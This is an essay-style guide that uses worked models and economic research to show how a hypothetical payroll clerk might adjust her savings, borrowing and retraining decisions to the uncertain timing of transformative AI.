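Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026), in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, found that workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings over the next year. That estimate controls for income, recent saving and many other characteristics. Economists generally expect the opposite, that people who fear for their jobs will save more so that they have something to live on. The researchers, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, used two waves of a national survey with a panel of about 1,300 American household heads, and studied those who had jobs. The share of these workers who expected to save a smaller share of their earnings rose from 11% in December 2024 to 21% in December 2025.

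Other results suggest that many of the worried people were short of money. In 2025, 35% of workers who could afford less than the year before expected to save less, compared with 11% of those whose purchasing power had not fallen. Among workers with no worries about AI, being able to afford less raised the chance of expecting to save less by 13 percentage points. Also being worried about AI nearly doubled that effect. Higher earners were less likely to expect to save less. Another possible explanation is that worried people have concluded money will soon be useless, but nothing in the survey tests that.

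Some of the worried workers may also expect to lose their jobs and be living off savings within the year. Those over 45 were especially likely to expect to save less. The researchers define saving as income that a person neither spends nor invests, so someone who plans to move money into shares might also say she will save less.

The gap between worried and unworried workers also narrowed, from roughly 15 points in 2024 to about 5 in 2025, because many more unworried workers had begun to expect lower saving. Only about one in ten respondents feared losing their own job to AI in 2025, so that wave included at most about 130 such people. The survey measured expected rather than actual saving.

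Other surveys suggest that people worry about income more than they expect abundance. Cameron (2026), in *Why Gen Z's wealth-building future could be threatened by AI*, cites an October survey by the retirement firm TIAA in which 40% of respondents, and 51% of the youngest adults, saw AI in the workplace as a threat to their retirement plans. People who expected the abundance Musk predicts would have no reason to feel threatened. If workers like these save less, it is probably because they have less to save, and the people most exposed if AI arrives early may have the smallest reserves when it does.

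### Scaling savings to the odds

Mowshowitz recommends saving most, but not all, of what it would make sense to save for retirement in a normal world. One simple rule of thumb is to multiply your normal savings by the probability that transformative AI will *not* arrive before you retire. If Ruth estimates that probability at 50%, she would cut her savings from $300 a month to $150. The person who proposed the rule suspected that the right amount was somewhat higher, and a small model shows when it is.

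Ruth has a fixed amount to divide between two equal periods, the present and her old age. She saves a share *s* of it, earns no interest, and believes there is a probability *q* that the savings will matter. An extra dollar is worth 1/*c*^*g* to her when she is spending *c*. The number *g* measures how much she dislikes living on little. If her spending halves, an extra dollar becomes twice as valuable to her when *g* is 1 and four times as valuable when *g* is 2. The best plan makes the last dollar worth the same in both periods, after allowing for the chance that she won't need it later:

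1/(1 − *s*)^*g* = *q*/*s*^*g*, which gives *s*/(1 − *s*) = *q*^(1/*g*)

If her savings are certain to matter, *q* is 1 and she saves half of what she has. The table gives her best saving as a percentage of that normal amount.

| Chance that savings matter | Rule of thumb | *g* = 1 | *g* = 2 | *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 88% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 62% | 74% |
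| 10% | 10% | 18% | 48% | 63% |

At even odds, the rule of thumb would leave Ruth with three quarters of her money now and one quarter in old age. With *g* at 1, a dollar would then be worth three times as much to her in old age as it is now. Even after halving that for the odds, the dollar is worth 1.5 times as much in old age, so she should move some money back. She should stop when a dollar in old age is worth exactly twice as much as a dollar now, which happens at 67% of normal saving. The rule cuts too much because it treats all her savings as equally valuable, when each cut makes the remaining savings more valuable. This effect is stronger the more she dislikes poverty, so the more she dislikes it, the less she should cut.

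The two-period model exaggerates the difference, though, because few people save half of everything they have. A state pension changes the answer as well. These are the results at even odds under other assumptions:

| Assumption | *g* = 1 | *g* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She normally saves half | 67% | 83% |
| She normally saves 15% | 54% | 74% |
| She normally saves half before counting a state pension that covers 40% of spending in old age | 44% | 71% |
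| The same, with a state pension that covers 70% | 0% | 43% |

The rule of thumb is nearly right for someone who saves 15% and whose *g* is 1. A generous state pension can justify saving less than the rule suggests, since the pension guards against the worst poverty. The average American retiree receives $2,095 a month from Social Security, according to Tiarsmith. That would cover 70% of living costs like Ruth's, if it were still being paid.

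The model also helps with the argument about enormous investment returns. If each dollar saved becomes *R* dollars, the formula turns into:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = (*q* × *R*^(1 − *g*))^(1/*g*)

When *g* is 1, *R* doesn't affect how much Ruth should save. Higher returns make each saved dollar grow more, but they also leave her richer, so an extra dollar means less to her, and the two effects cancel. When *g* is 2, high returns are a reason to save *less*, because she can reach a comfortable old age with a smaller sum. They are a reason to save more only when *g* is below 1, meaning that she would value extra money almost as much when rich as when poor. At *g* = 0.5, even a 10% chance of a thousandfold return would justify saving 91% of her money. A *g* that low might fit somebody who hopes to buy centuries of extra life, but not Ruth, who mainly wants to keep her house.

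### Which futures make savings matter

The bigger flaw in the rule of thumb is that it uses only the probability that AI won't have arrived by retirement, which treats savings as useless in every other future. Savings would be useless if everyone had died or had plenty, but Ruth would need them most if AI arrived early and no support followed.

Suppose, for illustration, that she assigns a 10% chance to early AI with support, 15% to early AI without support, 40% to the gradual scenario and 35% to the late one. She thinks there is a 25% chance that AI still won't have arrived when she turns 65, so under the rule of thumb she would save a quarter of her normal amount. But her savings matter in the late scenario, in early AI without support and, she guesses, in half of the gradual cases, so *q* is 70%. In the basic two-period model, she should save 82% of her normal amount if *g* is 1 and 91%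 if *g* is 2.

Early AI without support deserves particular attention because other sources of income could fail at the same time. In the version of the model with *g* at 2 and a state pension that covers 40% of spending in old age, Ruth would save 75% of normal if she counted only the late and gradual cases, which have a combined probability of 55%. Adding a 15% chance of early AI with neither support nor a pension raises that to 99%, which removes nearly all of the case for cutting back. She should therefore count her state pension only in the futures where she expects the government to keep paying it.

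That calculation assumes she can spend her savings when she needs them, which isn't true of her retirement account.

### Money within reach and money for old age

If Ruth's wages stop when she is 41, she won't be able to draw on her retirement account for another 19 years. She therefore needs buffer savings, which are money she can get quickly to cover living costs when her income stops. She should decide how much to keep in them separately from how much to put in her pension.

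Earlier figures suggested that a full year of living costs is worth holding in cash if the chance of early AI without support is above about 12%. But the first months of cash are more useful than the last ones. Each month of living costs she holds in cash, $3,000, loses her about $450 in returns by the end of 2031. If the first month would save her $5,000 in panic borrowing and late fees, it is worth holding if the chance she will need it is above 8%. If a thirteenth month would save her only $1,500, the chance she will need it must be above 23%, and she is less likely to need a thirteenth month than a first.

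A buffer also takes a long time to build. Redirecting her whole $300 a month would take ten years to produce $36,000, but only 30 months to produce $9,000, which is three months of costs. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that only 55% of American adults told the Federal Reserve they had three months of expenses saved, down from 59% in 2021. For someone with no reserve, pausing retirement contributions for about two years can be a sensible way to start one, because making up for the pause later costs little.

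Employer matching complicates this. If Ruth's employer adds 50 cents to each dollar she contributes, she can choose between $1 in cash and $1.50 that stays locked up until she is 60. Let *e* be the chance that she will need the money sooner, and let *k* be how many times more valuable a dollar would be to her in that emergency than at 60. If the locked money is worth nothing to her in an emergency, the account is better when:

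*e* < 0.5/(0.5 + *k*)

If Ruth has no reserve, *k* might be 4, and the matched account is better only if the chance of an emergency is below 11%. Once she has several months of cash, an extra dollar would help her less in an emergency. If *k* falls to 1, the matched account is better at any chance below 33%. So Ruth should usually save a few months of cash first, then save enough for retirement to collect the whole match. The formula slightly undervalues the account, because she would still have the locked $1.50 at 60 even if an emergency came first.

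Americans face an easier choice because they can withdraw their retirement money early. If a worker with a 20% tax rate puts $1,000 of pay into an account where withdrawals are taxed instead of contributions, the full $1,000 goes in. If she kept that pay out of the account, she would have $800 after tax.

| If she empties the account soon afterwards | What she keeps |
|---|---|
| No match, 20% tax and a 10% penalty | $700 |
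| No match, tax rate down to 10% because she has lost her job, and a 10% penalty | $800 |
| A 50% match, 20% tax and a 10% penalty | $1,050 |

The match more than covers the penalty, as long as the employer doesn't take it back from people who leave early. Without a match, the penalty costs her $100, unless losing her job also lowers her tax rate. Mowshowitz argues that the tax advantages exceed the penalty within a fairly small number of years. If tax would cut a 7% return to 6% outside the account, the advantages take about 14 years to exceed the penalty at a steady 20% tax rate. That is too slow to give someone who expects AI by 2031 a reason to use an unmatched account.

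*Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (Kaufman, 2024) describes ways to avoid the penalty under the rules as of February 2024. A worker with a Roth 401(k), which takes money that has already been taxed, can move it into an individual Roth account and withdraw her own contributions without tax or penalty. Some employers allow the move only after she leaves the company, but being laid off counts as leaving. The rules also allowed savers to take a series of roughly equal payments before the normal age of 59½, or to withdraw money for certain hardships. These rules change, so an American saver should check them with her plan before relying on them.

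Kaufman also points out that retirement money has more legal protection. About the first $1.5 million is safe in a bankruptcy, and means-tested programs generally ignore it while counting ordinary savings. If AI comes early and public support depends on need, a large cash reserve could disqualify someone from payments until she had spent most of it, whereas her retirement money might not count.

### Borrowing with no plan to repay

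If savings might become worthless, debts might too. Someone who believes this could borrow heavily, spend the money and expect never to repay it.

Suppose Ruth borrows $20,000 at 10% interest over five years and spends it. If AI comes late, she repays $425 a month, or about $25,500 in total. If AI comes after two years and her wages stop, she still owes about $13,200, and the loan raises her monthly costs from $3,000 to $3,425. A cash reserve meant to last a year then lasts ten and a half months. Even if she receives support payments, they may be designed to cover basic living costs and not a loan. The plan works only if everyone dies, lenders stop collecting, or people become so rich that the debt is trivial.

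Lenders will also advance Ruth only so much, so a loan for a holiday in 2027 reduces what she could borrow in an emergency in 2030. Mowshowitz points out that even someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone by 2050 should expect many loans to come due while people are still alive, possibly when money would be most useful.

Todd thinks long-term borrowing at a fixed rate may prove advantageous in an AI boom. If interest rates rose to 10%, roughly the level in Maresca's model, a borrower who had locked in 5% would be paying half the going rate. A mortgage is the obvious way to do this, but the low rate helps only if the borrower can still make the payments, and the house ties her to one place. Before Ruth borrows because she expects a boom, she should check how many months of payments she could make without a salary.

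## Choosing skills and training that keep their value

Ruth's savings might cover her for some months after her wages stop. Once they run out, she would need a skill that somebody still pays for. The accountancy course is her obvious candidate, but whether it is a good one depends on how much it builds on her payroll knowledge, how soon its higher pay would start and how long that pay would last.

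### How much a worker takes to the next job

A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker goes on using most of what he knows, while one who becomes a baker starts almost from scratch. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, turned this difference into a measurement. They treat a job as a mix of tasks, and call two jobs close if they mix the tasks in similar proportions. In their simplest version there are only two kinds of task, analytical and manual, and a worker who changes jobs keeps this share of her task skills:

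Share kept = 1 − |*a* − *b*|

Here *a* and *b* are the weights on analytical tasks in the old job and the new one. A worker who moves from a weight of 0.75 to 0.5 keeps 75% of their skills, and one who moves from purely analytical to purely manual work keeps none.

They then measured the distances between real occupations in Germany, using a survey of 30,000 employees about their tasks and the job histories of more than 100,000 workers from 1975 to 2001. Bakers and cooks were very close. The longest move in the data was from banker to unskilled construction worker. Workers who lost a job and found similar work took a 12% pay cut, and those who had to move to very distant work lost almost three times as much. In the 2010 published version, Gathmann and Schönberg attribute up to 52% of wage growth to skills that carry over in this way.

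On Ruth's $60,000, a 12% cut would leave $52,800, and a cut of about 35% would leave $39,000. Part of accountancy's appeal is that it is close to payroll, but the tasks that carry over are the ones software could take from both jobs. Suppose the nearby job pays $52,800 while it lasts and leaves her with nothing if AI takes it, and the distant job is safe and pays $39,000. The distant job then pays more on average if the chance of losing the nearby one exceeds 26%. Closeness to an old job, which economists normally count as protection, protects much less against a technology that affects similar jobs together.

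### How skills go out of date

David Deming and Kadeem Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly employers' requirements changed. Graduates in computer science, engineering and business start with a large pay advantage that shrinks rapidly, and many of them move to slower-changing occupations as they gain experience. Deming and Noray's explanation is that workers in fast-changing fields keep learning on the job, but their older skills become obsolete. A high starting salary is therefore a poor guide to a degree's value over a career.

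In *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (2017), Eric Hanushek and colleagues compared general and vocational education over working lives in 11 countries. Vocational training helped people find work when they were young, but later in life they were less likely to be employed than people with a general education, especially in countries that rely on apprenticeships. The researchers think people with a general education adapt more easily when technology changes. Comparing age groups could mislead if different kinds of people chose vocational training in different decades, but Austrian data on workers whose plants had closed showed a similar pattern.

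These findings all come from economies where technology made some skills obsolete but left most others valuable, so displaced workers could move to other work. General education kept its value because people could learn the next job and machines couldn't. If AI can learn it too, that advantage may disappear, and a trade that requires manual work at unfamiliar sites could keep its value longer than a degree. The older evidence is a fair guide to the late scenario and to much of the gradual one, but Ruth can't use it to judge which education would hold up better if AI came early. The job advertisement data end in 2019, so they don't show how fast skills are losing value now.

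AI's effect on a skill also depends on how it changes the task. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) distinguish tasks that AI makes faster, tasks it makes simpler and tasks it automates entirely. If AI makes payroll faster, Ruth can serve more firms and her knowledge may be worth more. If AI makes payroll so simple that any office worker can run it, her knowledge loses value even though a person still does the work.

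### What a course is worth if the extra pay may vanish

Suppose a course raises yearly pay by *w*, starting after *T* years of training. Each year there is a chance *h* that the extra pay vanishes for good. With interest rate *r* and *N* years from today until retirement, the extra pay is worth

*w* × [e^(−(*r*+*h*)*T*) − e^(−(*r*+*h*)*N*)] / (*r* + *h*)

The chance of vanishing works like extra interest, because both make distant pay count for less. The first exponential marks down everything for the wait until training ends, and the second removes the pay she would have received after retirement. These are the values for extra pay of $15,000 a year, interest of 3% and 40 years to retirement:

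| Course | *h* = 0 | *h* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | $293,000 | $68,000 |
| One year | $335,000 | $101,000 |
| Four years, after fees and lost pay | $142,000 | −$83,000 |
| One year, after fees and lost pay | $295,000 | $61,000 |

The last two rows assume that each year of full-time study costs $10,000 in fees and $30,000 in lost pay. With *h* at 10%, the extra pay has a 33% chance of vanishing before a four-year student graduates, compared with about 10% for a one-year student. The table slightly overstates the cost of the long course, since AI might also have ended the job the student gave up, in which case she lost less pay by studying.

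It also favors the short course, because one year of training rarely raises pay as much as four. But with *h* at 10%, a one-year course that adds $10,100 a year is worth as much, before costs, as a four-year course that adds $15,000. Without the risk, the one-year course would need to add $13,100 to match it.

Ruth would study in the evenings and keep her salary. If her three-year course costs $12,000 in fees and takes 1,200 hours, which she values at $20 each, the total cost is $36,000. She will turn 65 in 29 years.

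| Yearly chance that the extra pay vanishes | Value of $15,000 a year | After her $36,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $247,000 | $211,000 |
| 5% | $129,000 | $93,000 |
| 10% | $75,000 | $39,000 |
| 20% | $33,000 | −$3,000 |
| 30% | $17,000 | −$19,000 |

She breaks even at an annual chance of about 19%. A 20% chance of an event within five years, roughly Ord's figure for transformative AI, equals 4.5% a year, and a 50% chance within five years equals 14% a year. The course would pay off at either rate, provided it really adds $15,000. If it adds $9,000, the break-even point drops to about 12%, so the course would pay off at 4.5% but not at 14%.

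### Why a constant risk is doubtful

If Ruth's skill survives for ten years, that is good evidence that it is hard to replace and so more likely to survive the eleventh. A constant *h* ignores this evidence, which matters a lot when she doesn't know *h*. If she thinks *h* is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, her average is 10%, but the course is worth about $140,000 to her, not the $75,000 that a constant 10% gives. Her gain if the risk is zero is far larger than the $3,000 she loses if it is 20%. Putting a single middling risk into the formula will therefore undervalue long training.

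The opposite error is also possible, because the risk could stay close to zero for a few years and then jump once AI can do the whole job and employers have installed it. If the extra pay were certain to end five years from now, Ruth's course would bring in about $27,000, less than it cost her. On the same assumption, the four-year course would be worth $13,000 before costs and the one-year course $55,000.

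Extra pay may shrink gradually instead of vanishing overnight. In the formula, a steady 10% yearly decline gives the same result as a 10% yearly chance of losing all the extra pay, but the decline would be much easier for Ruth to manage because she would see it coming. The formula also keeps *w* fixed, although her pay could rise while software does part of the work. She would do better to run the formula with several patterns of risk than to search for one correct *h*.

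### Todd's four marks of a skill that gains value

Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from the idea that automation lowers the value of the skills it replaces and raises the value of whatever is still missing. Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, gives four marks of a skill likely to gain:

- AI finds it hard. He expects AI to struggle most with messy projects that take years and have no clear measure of success, with physical work in unpredictable places, and where customers or the law want a person.
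- People need it to put AI to use, as with directing and checking AI systems or building data centers.
- It produces something the world would buy much more of if the price fell. Cheaper taxis led people to take more rides, but nobody files a second tax return because the first one got cheaper.
- Other people can't learn it quickly. Demand for restaurant servers may well grow, but newcomers can train fast, and that holds wages down.

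A good skill has at least two of the marks. A tailor who makes Neapolitan suits by hand has the first and probably the last, but better AI doesn't increase demand for his work, so Todd expects his income only to keep pace with everyone else's. The skills Todd rates highly include using AI on real problems, management, and specialist trades such as data-center electrical work.

Accountancy does only moderately well. The qualification takes years, which keeps newcomers out, and clients may want a person to answer for the accounts. But much of the demand is for annual returns that firms file whatever they cost, so lower prices wouldn't create much more of this work. Todd expects software to take over more and more routine accounting, leaving the complicated cases to a possibly smaller number of accountants. If Ruth enrols, she should aim for those cases.

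His first mark is the one most likely to go out of date. In June 2025, he wrote that AI could manage coding tasks of only about an hour, and he listed original conceptual insight among the hardest things to automate. He also warned that faster progress could overturn his assessment. Fifteen months later, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Price can also outweigh a preference for human work. He notes that most couples would like live musicians at their wedding, but most end up with a recording.

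### Plumbing, and moving with demand

In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi (2026), who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, Todd argued against skipping university to learn a trade just because physical work is harder to automate. He thinks students should first consider what skills pay today, then whether that pay is rising or falling. A student who could become a consultant would earn much less as a plumber, and plumbers' wages might take a long time to overtake consultants'. He would recommend that she pursue office work that relies on management, social skills or messy judgment. He thinks AI strengthens the case for a trade only for someone already torn between that and college.

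In an invented example, a consultant earns $90,000 a year and a plumber earns $60,000. If the consultant's wage falls by 3% a year while the plumber's rises by 3%, the wages cross after almost seven years, but the plumber's total earnings don't catch up for more than 13. If both wages instead stay flat and consulting pay stops after five years, the consultant is $150,000 ahead at that point, and the plumber overtakes her two and a half years later unless she finds other work. The case against plumbing therefore depends on consulting pay declining gradually or on the consultant being able to find other work.

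It also applies less to Ruth than to a student with a consulting offer, because she has less pay to lose. But she would have to pay a mortgage and support a child on an apprentice's wages.

Todd told Qureshi that robots will eventually do physical work too, so he isn't looking for work that will always be safe from automation. He advises people to move to whatever is most valuable at the time and to expect to move again. This favors working at small, growing organisations, where people take on varied duties early, and being cautious about long training such as medicine or a PhD, though he accepts one or two years of training. He also thinks a month or two of learning to code may be worth more than it used to be, even if years of it are worth less.

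### If no skill is safe for long

Retraining as demand shifts works only while people can learn a new skill faster than AI can. If each move takes *T* years of training and the new skill then pays for *D* years, a worker earns for *D*/(*D* + *T*) of her time. With one year of training and four years of work, she earns for 80% of her time. If AI masters the skill one year after she finishes training, that share falls to 50%, and if it takes only six months, to 33%. She would then do better to stop paying for courses and take whatever unskilled work exists.

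Some prominent people expect a future closer to this one. In a survey of the debate for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil places the economist Anton Korinek and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among "the alarmed", who expect AI to have a large, rapid effect on work that leaves workers worse off. The pessimistic argument is that earlier machines each did one kind of work, so people moved to other kinds, but a system that can learn nearly any task, combined with capable robots, would take over those too.

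Todd takes this possibility seriously and cites an Epoch AI model in which, on its default assumptions, wages rise about tenfold until 2037 and then collapse. They don't collapse if some tasks, even 1%, always need people. He concludes that a person's next step is the same either way, because partial automation comes first and raises wages. But this doesn't hold for everyone. The tenfold rise is an average, so Ruth could still lose her job at the start of it. And if the period of high wages turns out to be short, a three-year course could take up much of it.

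*Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, reaches a much more reassuring conclusion. In its model of the next 20 years, long-run unemployment stays below 6.5% even when the cost of adopting AI falls by 90% and nine times as much work becomes exposed to it, partly because workers retrain. But the model relies on an estimate from past data that AI and labor strongly complement each other, and it assumes that AI learns from data workers produce on the job. An AI that could learn without people would remove the dependence on workers that keeps them employed in the model.

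Past data can't settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how fast future AI will learn. Both sides give Ruth a reason to prefer training she can finish and use quickly, but they disagree about whether she should pay for anything longer.

### What happened to people who retrained

The best American evidence comes from a federal program that pays for training or job-search help, mostly for people who are poor or have lost their jobs. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) matches workers in about 108,000 periods of training from 2012 to 2023 with similar workers who received only job-search help. Among workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, those who trained later earned about $1,470 more per quarter, or roughly 14%. Workers from less exposed occupations gained more.

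People who trained for jobs with a lot of AI-exposed work gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than exposed workers as a whole. After adding data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues estimate that exposed workers gained about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024. They attribute most of the increase to people moving into less exposed occupations. This seems to conflict with Todd's advice to get closer to AI, but they could both be true if directing AI pays well and subsidised courses rarely lead to jobs that involve it.

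Ruth has reason to be careful with these numbers. They cover only three quarters after training, so they can't show how long the gains last. Caseworkers decided who got training and may have picked the more determined applicants. The first version of the paper found that the gains came mainly from years when employers were desperate for staff. Ruth would face the opposite if AI came early and put many clerical workers out of work at once. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that a study of mostly lower-income displaced workers doesn't justify telling everyone to take a training course.

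Even so, the results help check the $15,000 in Ruth's calculation. A gain of $1,470 a quarter is about $5,900 a year in 2010 dollars, or very roughly $9,000 today. A full accountancy qualification should add more than a typical subsidised course, but she needs evidence from local employers before she counts on $15,000.

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from 23 million records of the same program. Of the participants whose jobs they could trace, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. But fewer than 5% of participants received any formal training, which explains much of the contrast with Hyman and colleagues, who measured the effect of training on those who received it.

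Jacobs and Canedy scored each person on changes in pay and in how routine the work was, and counted any improvement in the combined score as a success.

| Group | Share who improved |
|---|---|
| No formal training | 58% |
| Any formal training | 61% |
| Registered apprenticeship | 71% |
| Training customised for an employer | 71% |
| Aged 20 to 24 | 65% |
| Aged 35 to 39 | 59% |
| Aged 60 to 64 | 47% |

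Only about 1% of the records had enough detail for this score, and most of the improvement came from higher pay. People often enter training just after their pay has fallen, so some of it would have recovered anyway. The good results for apprenticeships and customised courses fit earlier research, and they make sense because an employer is already involved when the training starts.

The score measures routine work, not exposure to AI, and the two can differ greatly. The most common job after training was heavy truck driving, which 16% of trainees took. Todd lists driving among the skills whose future looks uncertain. A program that moves people out of routine work can therefore still move them into jobs that AI may later automate.

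### Which workers can adapt

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) ranks 356 occupations, covering 96% of the American workforce, by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Its index gives equal weight to accessible savings, skills that fit other growing jobs, the density of the local job market, and age. Older workforces score lower. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptability, and most of them do clerical and administrative work.

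Payroll clerks are in that last group. They score 15 on a scale where 50 is the typical American worker, and their occupation is also among the most exposed. Ruth may be better placed than this, because the score describes an average payroll clerk and she is only 36. She can also improve her own position by building accessible savings, which count for as much in the index as transferable skills and may be quicker for her to increase.

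Moving to one of the jobs nearest to hers would do little to protect her, because tax preparers, insurance claims clerks and general office clerks are also in the most exposed quarter. Manning and Aguirre warn that their rankings are based on past job losses, and that AI could make whole skills redundant across many occupations. They add that an influx of displaced clerks could make a safe field such as child care less safe.

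Employment can grow even in occupations that are highly exposed to AI. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 exposed occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. But one of the 18, medical secretaries and assistants, was growing fast, even though Manning and Aguirre give medical secretaries a higher exposure score than payroll clerks.

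Workers already in an occupation can lose pay even when demand for it grows. Papanikolaou's (2025) comment on Manning and Aguirre's work, *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, describes research on American workers from 1980 to 2010. When a new technology raised demand for an occupation, newcomers earned more, but existing workers earned slightly less on average. Older workers and those paid more than others in their occupation lost the most, probably because they were skilled in the old way of working.

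AI's effect has been different so far, since the shortfall in exposed jobs is among young workers, not people of Ruth's age. That may change when employers redesign the work around AI. Either way, a forecast that accountancy will grow wouldn't guarantee her a job in it, and learning the new tools in her current job is an easy precaution.

### Testing a course before paying for it

When the future is uncertain, a course should pay for itself soon. To estimate when it would, Ruth can add the length of the course to the number of years the extra pay would take to cover its cost. These examples use invented costs and assume she starts in January 2027.

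| Course | Cost, including her time | Extra pay per year | Cost recovered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full accountancy qualification, three years | $36,000 | $15,000 | Mid-2032 |
| First-year certificate only | $12,000 | $4,000 | Early 2031 |
| Two months on checking AI-run payroll | $1,500 | $1,500 | Early 2028 |

Only the full qualification fails to recover its cost by the end of 2031, when the early scenarios end. That isn't enough to reject it, because payback time doesn't include what she would earn afterwards, and if AI came late the qualification would be worth far more than the other two. She can use the test to see how much she would be risking on AI not coming early. Whether to enrol now or defer is a separate decision.

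She should also find out what she would have if she stopped halfway. Suppose employers would pay her $4,000 more after the first year, $8,000 more after the second and $15,000 more after the third. With a 10% yearly risk, the course is then worth about $85,000, compared with $75,000 if nothing counts until the final exam. More importantly, if payroll work disappeared after 18 months, she would already hold a certificate. She might find out whether employers value it by calling a few people who hire bookkeepers, but not by reading the provider's brochure.

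Finally, a skill is safer if it is useful in several jobs that wouldn't all disappear for the same reason. If a qualification leads to three jobs and each has an independent 50% chance of being automated, the chance of losing all three is 12.5%. If a single advance in AI would automate all three, the chance is still 50%, and having three options is no safer than having one. The same advance would probably automate bookkeeping, tax preparation and payroll. Running a building firm's finances might survive it, because somebody has to visit sites and negotiate with suppliers. Ruth could collect ten job advertisements that ask for the qualification and cross out those that describe only work done at a screen. If she crosses out all ten, she should pay for the course only if she is willing to bet that AI will arrive late.

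## Which commitments to make now and which to delay

Ruth could enrol in the accountancy course in January 2027, or she could wait a year to see how AI changes payroll work. She faces the same choice over buying a larger house, moving abroad or having a second child. Waiting usually means giving something up, even if uncertainty makes it feel safe. It helps only if she learns something useful before she has to choose.

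### What it is worth to decide later

Option value is the value of being able to decide later, with more information. Economists first analyzed it in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible development of land whose natural value will become clearer with time. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He found that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

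The averages don't show that a planner who waits can choose differently in different cases. In an example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, a forest left standing for one period and then kept yields 320 if it proves very valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it after that period yields 140 either way. A planner who waits can therefore keep the forest for 320 in the first case and clear it for 140 in the second. A planner who has already cleared it can't get the 320.

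The measure can be written as:

Option value = (average result of choosing best in each case) − (result of the choice that is best on average)

In their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a similar idea to firms, such as one deciding whether to build a factory before it knows what its product will sell for. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that their option value has the same form as the one for land, though the OECD cites later work that treats the two as distinct but related. Fisher adds that waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns in the meantime.

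Option value can be large. Simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) suggest that a firm may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Ruth shouldn't copy that rule, because each year she waits is one year less to use a qualification. But the OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary values right. Ruth should likewise find out whether the course adds $15,000 a year before considering when to take it.

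### When waiting a year pays

Suppose a commitment is worth 100 to Ruth if AI comes late and −40 if it comes early, and she puts the chance of early AI at 40%. Committing now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 40, or 44 on average. Waiting a year loses her 10 whatever happens, and never committing is worth 0.

If she learns for certain during the year which case she is in, she commits only if AI is late, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, compared with 44 for committing now. The option value is 60 − 44 = 16 before subtracting the 10 lost to the delay. If she learns nothing, she makes the same commitment a year later and gets 44 − 10 = 34.

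Real news falls somewhere between. Say a signal is right with probability *q* whether AI is early or late, and she commits only if it points to late AI:

Value of waiting = 60*q* − 16(1 − *q*) − 10 = 76*q* − 26

That is more than 44 only if *q* is above 70/76, or about 92%.

| How often the signal is right | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 34 | Commit now |
| 75% | 34 | Commit now |
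| 85% | 38.6 | Commit now |
| 90% | 42.4 | Commit now |
| 95% | 46.2 | Wait |
| 100% | 50 | Wait |

A signal that is right 75% of the time has no value to Ruth, because she should commit even after it warns her of early AI. She should act on a warning only if the signal is right at least 79% of the time. Even at 90%, acting on warnings saves her 14.4 on average, but the false ones lose her 6, and the remaining 8.4 is less than she loses by waiting.

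The 92% accuracy she needs from a signal depends on how much she would lose if AI came early. If she would lose 120 instead of 40, a signal that is right 65% of the time would justify waiting. If she would lose only 20, no signal would, because even a perfect one would prevent an average loss of 8, and she would lose 10 by waiting. So waiting makes most sense for commitments that could do her serious harm. For other commitments, keeping an option open is worth little if she learns nothing before it expires.

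### How much a year can teach

Ord argues in his Forethought essay that the uncertainty will last until the events are upon us. If he is right, Ruth won't get a signal that is 92% accurate until about the time her choice stops mattering.

The coming year could be an exception. In their November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If none arrives by the end of that year, the case for very early AI will be somewhat weaker. But Ruth would learn mainly about AI companies from either result, and much less about how soon her employer will replace its payroll staff.

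Ruth can learn other things faster if she does more than wait. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", where information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does. But Ruth won't find out by waiting whether she can pass accountancy exams after a day's work. In a column for The Harvard Crimson, Roman Ugarte and Oskar Schulz advise students to do things that give them data. They argue that someone torn between the public sector and venture capital learns little about either by going into management consulting.

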